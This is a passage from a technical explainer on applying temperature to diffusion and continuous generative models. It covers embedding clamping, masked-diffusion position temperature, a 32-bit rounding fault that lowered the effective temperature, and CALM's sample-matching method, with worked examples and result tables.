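where P_A and P_B are their shares of the samples. A sampler that doubles the ratio shifts this difference by 0.69 kT. A known energy also lets the program detect and correct the network's errors, and small molecules have few enough coordinates for the weights to remain usable.

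Even then, a diffusion model is not always the best tool. Nguyen and colleagues found that a long run of a weighted-particle method, with no network, was slightly more accurate on the 13-particle system for the same number of energy calculations. Training a network is worthwhile when people will draw many samples from it.

For images, the energy needed for the correction is unknown, there are too many dimensions for the weights to work, and exact tempering over pixels would mostly change texture. With 64 times the usual computation, it would probably be better to generate more images and choose among them. For text, a low token-by-token temperature is the sensible default. When only one answer is needed and extra computation is available, the simple search for probable texts is worth trying before power sampling.

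## Diffusion models of text and other models where a temperature is available

A continuous diffusion model has no native temperature because none of its steps computes probabilities for the alternatives. Many diffusion models of text do assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary, as a standard autoregressive language model does. Some autoregressive models generate continuous vectors and compute no such probabilities. Whether a model can have a native temperature therefore depends on what each step outputs, regardless of whether the model is autoregressive or a diffusion model.

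### Diffusion over word embeddings

One way to apply continuous diffusion to text is to represent each token by an embedding, a vector that the model learns during training. The sampler turns noise into a sequence of vectors, as it would for an image. The program then replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest, a step known as clamping. The sampler never computes token probabilities, so, like an image model's sampler, it has no temperature.

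Buzzard tested two substitutes on a model that paraphrases questions from the website Quora. One of them, stochastic clamping, picks at random among the nearby tokens. If y is the generated vector and e_w is the embedding of token w, the program draws w with a probability proportional to

exp( −‖e_w − y‖ / τ ).

Buzzard prints the distance without the minus sign, which would favour the most distant tokens. Suppose three tokens lie at distances of 1, 1.5 and 3. At τ = 1 their probabilities are 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, and at τ = 0.5 they are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. At τ = 0 the program always takes the nearest token.

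This resembles a temperature, but the probabilities come from distances between embeddings, and the model does not estimate how well each token fits the sentence. Most of the wording is settled by the end of sampling, so random clamping then mostly replaces tokens with others that have similar embeddings.

Clamping has a larger effect when the program does it at every step. This "clamping trick", which comes from the earlier model Diffusion-LM, keeps the vectors close to real embeddings. In Buzzard's test with five sampling steps, it raised BLEU-4, the quality score, from 30.75 to 34.24. It also raised self-BLEU, the repetition score, from 59.54 to 81.76, because clamping at every step fixes the wording earlier. Making the clamping random at every step restored the lost diversity and still gave higher quality than no clamping. But every increase in τ lowered quality, and quality fell quickly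 above τ = 1. Stochastic clamping can therefore add diversity, but it can't produce better text than choosing the nearest tokens does.

Buzzard's other substitute for temperature is classifier-free guidance, conditioned on the original question. Quality peaked at a guidance scale of β = 2.5. For a question about a forgotten Gmail password, the outputs at β = 0.5 included "how do i lose my writing password?", while at β = 2.5 three of the five were "how do i reset gmail password?".

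Late in sampling, the predictions with and without the question often lie close to the same embedding, so most of the difference between them is error, which a constant guidance scale continues to multiply. Buzzard therefore tried a scale that decreases linearly to zero. This allowed a higher starting scale, of which 4 worked best, and reached a higher peak quality, but it was not better at every level of diversity. A scale that starts at 4 is below 1 for the last quarter of the run, which weakens the influence of the question, so decreasing the scale only to 1 might work better.

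The two methods can also work together. Guided predictions often lie far from any embedding, so clamping can change them unpredictably. Clamping both predictions before applying guidance gave better results. The table compares several settings with 20 sampling steps.

| Setting | BLEU-4 | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance, β = 0.75 | 25.79 | 44.24 |
| Ordinary sampling | 28.86 | 55.42 |
| Clamping at every step | 34.17 | 78.39 |
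| Clamping, then guidance at β = 3 | 34.81 | 88.64 |

Clamping accounts for almost all the gain in quality. Adding guidance raised BLEU-4 by only 0.6 points, made the outputs much more alike and doubled the number of network runs. The experiment covers one data set. Buzzard also gave the model the length of each correct answer, which inflates the quality scores, so the comparison between settings is more reliable than the scores.

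### Token probabilities from noisy embeddings

Other embedding models do estimate which token belongs in each position. As Dieleman explains in *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026), their networks train with the same loss as an ordinary language model, and they read the noisy vectors and output a probability for every token. The sampler then moves towards the average of all the embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. Dieleman and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 as "score interpolation".

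A program can temper these probabilities, which changes the point the sampler moves towards. Multiplying the score can't do this. Suppose a text is one token long and has two possible tokens, with embeddings at −3 and +3 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, like the two humps used earlier. While the noise is strong, the sampler moves towards the average, −1.8. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.94 and 0.06, which moves the point to −2.65, the correct average for the tempered distribution.

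The noise level needs a correction as well. With noise of variance s, the network's probability for token w at the noisy vector x is proportional to

π_w · exp( −‖x − e_w‖² / 2s ),

where π_w is the probability of the token before any noise. Raising this to the power β tempers π_w, as intended, but also multiplies the exponent by β, as if the noise were weaker than it is. Random movements early in the run then have too much influence on the final choice. In the example, with a stochastic sampler and very strong starting noise, the rarer token ends up with 15.6 per cent of the samples at β = 2, when it should have 5.9.

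The remedy is to change the noise level given to the network, as in variance-corrective time shifting. If the network receives βs as the noise variance, the β in the exponent cancels, and the sampler gives exactly the tempered distribution for a single token. For longer texts the result is approximate, because the network gives separate probabilities for each position rather than a probability for the whole text. Token-by-token temperature has a similar weakness. The calculation also assumes a perfect network, and a real one would receive vectors whose noise doesn't match the stated level.

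According to Dieleman, research on continuous diffusion for text almost stopped after 2023 and resumed in 2026. Several of the new models, including LangFlow and Categorical Flow Maps, train with the loss that requires token probabilities, so a temperature could be applied to those probabilities. Others, such as Embedded Language Flows, use contextual embeddings, in which a token's vector depends on the words around it. A network can't list a probability for every such vector, so temperature can't be applied to these models in the same way.

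Many of the new models are also designed to generate text in very few steps. If a model turns noise into text in a single deterministic step, the starting noise fixes every token. The token probabilities should then be close to 0 or 1, so changing the temperature would have little effect.

### Masked diffusion and its two temperatures

Masked diffusion works directly on tokens and uses blanks as its noise. During training, the program hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the network learns to predict them. To generate text, the program starts with only blanks, then repeatedly runs the network and fills one or more blanks until none are left. The network outputs a probability for every possible token at every blank, so the program can divide the logits by a temperature, as in an autoregressive model. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma belongs to a related family that corrupts text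 with random tokens instead of blanks and computes the same kind of probabilities.

The program must also choose which blank to fill next, and this choice can have its own temperature. A popular rule is to draw a candidate token for every blank and keep the candidates to which the network gave the highest probabilities. This improves the average answer but makes the answers more alike, as Olausson, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) show in *A Tale of Two Temperatures*, confirming an earlier finding by Ni and colleagues.

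Their example is a short Python program that could use either of two libraries, numpy or statistics. The network predicts some of the later code with high confidence, but not the line that imports the library. The rule therefore fills in that later code first. Once the code fits only one of the libraries, the import line has only one correct completion.

Raising the token temperature does little to solve this. Programs usually measure confidence with the original probabilities, so they fill the places in much the same order. The rule also cancels some of the added variety, because an unusual candidate has a low probability, so the program tends to leave that place blank and draw again at the next step.

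Olausson and colleagues instead choose the place at random. If c is the confidence at a blank, the program fills that blank next with a probability proportional to

c^(1/T_pos),

where T_pos is the position temperature. Suppose three blanks have confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Near T_pos = 0, the program always fills the first. At T_pos = 0.5 the three chances are 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07, and at T_pos = 1 they are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. At very high settings the order is completely random.

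The table gives the percentage of problems that LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, solved at least once in 1, 8 or 64 attempts. MBPP is a set of short programming problems, and MATH stands for MATH500. The token temperature was 0.8 throughout.

| Order of filling | MBPP, 1 | MBPP, 8 | MBPP, 64 | MATH, 1 | MATH, 8 | MATH, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident first | 39.1 | 55.4 | 67.4 | 34.1 | 56.6 | 73.4 |
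| Position temperature 1 | 28.7 | 57.7 | 76.6 | 28.4 | 55.0 | 75.2 |
| Random | 14.9 | 42.5 | 67.2 | 20.4 | 49.8 | 74.6 |
| Left to right | 30.3 | 57.7 | 76.8 | 29.6 | 56.5 | 77.0 |

Filling the most confident positions first is the better choice when only one answer is needed. The position temperature helps only when there are many attempts and a way to recognise the correct one. On MBPP it was ahead by the eighth attempt. On MATH it moved ahead only between the sixteenth and the thirty-second, by a margin that could be due to chance. With another model, Dream-7B, it brought no gain on the HumanEval programming problems even after 64 attempts.

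The position temperature did no better than filling from left to right, which needs no new setting. Its advantage is speed, when combined with a rule that fills several blanks at once. That rule, confidence thresholding, fills every blank whose confidence exceeds a threshold λ. The tempered version fills each blank with probability

1 / (1 + exp( −(c − λ)/T_pos )).

At λ = 0.6 and T_pos = 0.1, the three blanks above have chances of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05. On MATH, this method took 58 runs of the network per answer, compared with 243 for left-to-right filling. It needed about 4,000 runs in total to solve 70 per cent of the problems, half as many as left-to-right filling. Both comparisons use the same diffusion model, so they don't show that it is faster than an ordinary autoregressive model.

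The extra variety was less useful when the program had to choose an answer itself. With a large budget, taking the most common answer worked better with left-to-right filling, because the tempered method spread its answers more widely. When a separate model scored the answers and picked the best, the tempered method beat left-to-right filling, but so did thresholding without a temperature. The results were similar when Olausson and colleagues used the samples for reinforcement learning on a fixed budget of 72 hours. On GSM8K, the tempered method completed about twice as many training steps as left-to-right filling, but the final models were often no better than those trained with plain thresholding. Speed seems to explain much of the benefit in these tests.

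There is no rule yet for choosing the position temperature. Olausson and colleagues report only one sweep, on HumanEval, in which values of 0.5 and 1 worked best. A value of 0.1 behaved much like the most-confident-first rule, and 2 behaved much like a random order. The method worked less well on models that began as autoregressive models and had only brief diffusion training, possibly because these models perform poorly when blanks are filled in an unfamiliar order.

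### How rounding lowered the temperature unnoticed

Dieleman warns that diffusion models of text are easy to tune towards quality at the expense of diversity, which can make comparisons misleading. In *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that this had happened by accident in earlier evaluations of masked diffusion, because a rounding error had lowered the effective temperature.

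The fault lay in how the programs drew tokens. A common method takes a random number u between 0 and 1 for every option, computes

g = −log(−log u),

adds g to the logarithm of the option's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. This gives exactly the right probabilities if u can come as close to 1 as necessary. A 32-bit number below 1 can't exceed about 0.99999994, so g can't exceed 16.6. An improbable option needs a very large g to win, so the cap makes it win too rarely.

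The cap has almost no effect when a program draws a token once for each place. But the earlier programs divided sampling into thousands of small steps and, at each step, drew from a list that also included the option of leaving the place blank. With 10,000 steps, a blank has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being filled in an early step. A token with a probability of 0.001 therefore has a chance of only one in ten million at that step. Working through the formula, the cap multiplies the chance of a token with probability q by about

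exp( −0.0006 / q ).

A token with a probability of 0.01 keeps 94 per cent of its correct probability, a token with 0.001 keeps 55 per cent, and a token with 0.0001 keeps 0.3 per cent. In this example the fault resembles truncation more than a low temperature, because it mostly removes rare tokens. It gets worse with more steps, because the chance at each step is smaller.

The cap also affects the order in which blanks are filled. It reduces a blank's chance of being filled more when the probability is spread over many unlikely tokens than when one token is clearly the most likely. Blanks with one clearly most likely token therefore tend to fill first, as they would at a lower position temperature.

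Zheng and colleagues confirmed the cause by generating text with 32-bit numbers, 64-bit numbers, and 64-bit numbers under an artificial cap. Perplexity here comes from a separate language model, and a low value usually counts as good. Entropy measures how varied the tokens are within a text.

| How the program drew its random numbers | Entropy of the text | Perplexity of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Accurately, with 64 bits | 5.66 | 126.11 |
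| With 64 bits and an artificial cap | 5.12 | 28.64 |
| With 32 bits, as in the earlier evaluations | 5.17 | 31.24 |

Each row is an average over only eight texts, but the differences are very large. With the fault, masked diffusion seemed to overtake comparable autoregressive models at around 2,000 steps. At 50,000 steps its perplexity fell below 15, and one sample consisted largely of the word "lane". After the correction, the masked models had a perplexity of about 100, while the autoregressive models stayed below 40.

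Zheng and colleagues then deliberately lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8, using accurate random numbers. This gave a slightly better trade-off than the fault had, in far less time, but the autoregressive models still did much better. Those models were small by current standards, so the gap is weak evidence about today's masked models. A program can easily avoid the fault by using 64-bit random numbers, or by choosing the position first and then drawing a token for it once.

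### A small diffusion model for each piece of an image

Image models can also have a native temperature if they generate images from a fixed vocabulary of tokens. A separate network compresses the image into a grid of tokens, and an autoregressive or masked model predicts the tokens with a softmax. However, the limited vocabulary loses detail.

In *Autoregressive Image Generation without Vector Quantization*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) measured how much the vocabulary reduces image quality. They trained masked autoregressive models, which predict several pieces of an image at a time in random order, on ImageNet photographs. Without guidance, the version with a vocabulary had an FID of 8.79 at its best temperature, while the version with continuous vectors had an FID of 3.50. Much of the difference came from the compression, since compressing and restoring real photographs gave an FID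 of 5.87 with the vocabulary and 1.43 without it.

The continuous version has no softmax. A large network reads the known pieces and produces a vector that summarises what should come next. A small diffusion network, the diffusion head, then generates the missing piece from noise in 100 steps. Since the head computes no probabilities, Li, Tian and colleagues multiply the noise added at each step by a factor τ, one of the shortcuts that Dhariwal and Nichol had tried on whole images. They report that τ clearly affects FID and the Inception Score, and matters as much as temperature does in models with a vocabulary.

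The same shortcut blurred whole images at τ = 0.98, and the size of the pieces may explain the difference. Each piece has only 16 numbers, and the variance of 16 random numbers typically differs from its expected value by about 35 per cent. A shortfall of 4 per cent is therefore common when the head is trained, but it practically never occurs when a network is trained on 49,152 numbers at once. The surrounding pieces also limit what a missing piece can look like. If the remaining possibilities are close to a single Gaussian, reducing the noise tempers the distribution almost correctly. If the piece could still take several quite different forms, the head should make the same errors as any other sampler with reduced noise.

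The masked image models MaskGIT and MAGE, which have vocabularies, also apply a temperature when choosing which positions to fill. Li, Tian and colleagues later filled the positions in a completely random order instead, because that matches how the network was trained.

### Tempering from samples alone

A program can apply a temperature to a distribution without access to any probabilities, provided that the same outcome can occur more than once. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for CALM, a language model that generates four tokens at a time. One network compresses each chunk of four tokens into a vector of 128 numbers, from which it can restore over 99.9 per cent of the tokens. The language model predicts the next vector using a small head that turns random noise into a sampled vector in one pass, without producing any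 probabilities.

For β = 2, the program draws two chunks independently and keeps the result only if they are identical. Otherwise, it discards both and tries again. The probability that both draws give chunk x is p(x)², so the chunks it keeps are distributed in proportion to p(x)². Suppose three chunks have the following probabilities.

| Chunk | Probability | Chance that both draws give it | Share of the chunks kept |
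|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The two draws agree 38 per cent of the time, so the program needs 2.6 pairs on average, or 5.3 draws. For β = 4 all four draws have to agree, which takes 55 draws on average.

Shao and colleagues extend the method to non-integer exponents. For β = 2.5, the program first finds a chunk x on which two draws agree, and must then accept x with probability p(x)^0.5. To do so, it draws again and accepts x if the new draw matches. If it doesn't match, the program starts over with probability 0.5 and otherwise draws once more. After a second mismatch it starts over with probability 0.5/2, after a third with probability 0.5/3, and so on. The overall probability of accepting x is then exactly p(x)^0.5.

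The exact method needs many draws for real text, where a chunk has many possible continuations. With 1,000 equally likely chunks, it takes 2,000 draws on average at T = 0.5 and about 1,000 at T = 0.8. It also works only below T = 1, so it can't make the text more varied.

An approximation that needs less computation draws a batch of chunks and counts the matches within it. If A appears three times among ten draws and B twice, A forms three matching pairs and B forms one, so at β = 2 the program picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. If no chunk appears often enough for the chosen β, the program accepts smaller groups. The result approaches the tempered distribution as the batch grows.

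With realistic batch sizes, the effective temperature differs greatly from the nominal one. Shao and colleagues set T to 1/3 and varied the batch size. A batch of about 100 behaved like an ordinary language model at a temperature of 0.6, and a batch of 200 like one at 0.5. The batch size had more influence than the nominal temperature, so it is the better control. Varying it produced almost the same curve of accuracy and repetition as varying the temperature of an ordinary model. They measured both on runs of up to four tokens, so the results don't show how longer texts compare.

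Shao and colleagues temper whole chunks, so their method accounts for later tokens within a chunk, which token-by-token temperature does not. In the earlier example with two-token texts, a chunk of two tokens would cover the whole text, and the exact method would give the correct tempered distribution. When a text spans several chunks, the method still tempers each chunk without accounting for the ones that follow.

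The extra draws can run in parallel and need only the head and the decoder. But the head contains about 10 per cent of the model's parameters, so 100 draws take roughly as much computation as ten runs of the whole model. An ordinary model of the same size would produce four tokens in four runs. CALM's main advantage is that it needs less computation than ordinary models, and tempering it in this way can cancel that advantage. Shao and colleagues suggest looking for methods that need less computation, such as scaling the random input to the head, as Glow does.

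The method can't work for continuous images, because two independently generated images almost never match in every pixel. CALM's vectors are also continuous and would almost never be equal. Two samples can match only because the decoder turns each vector into one of a finite number of chunks.
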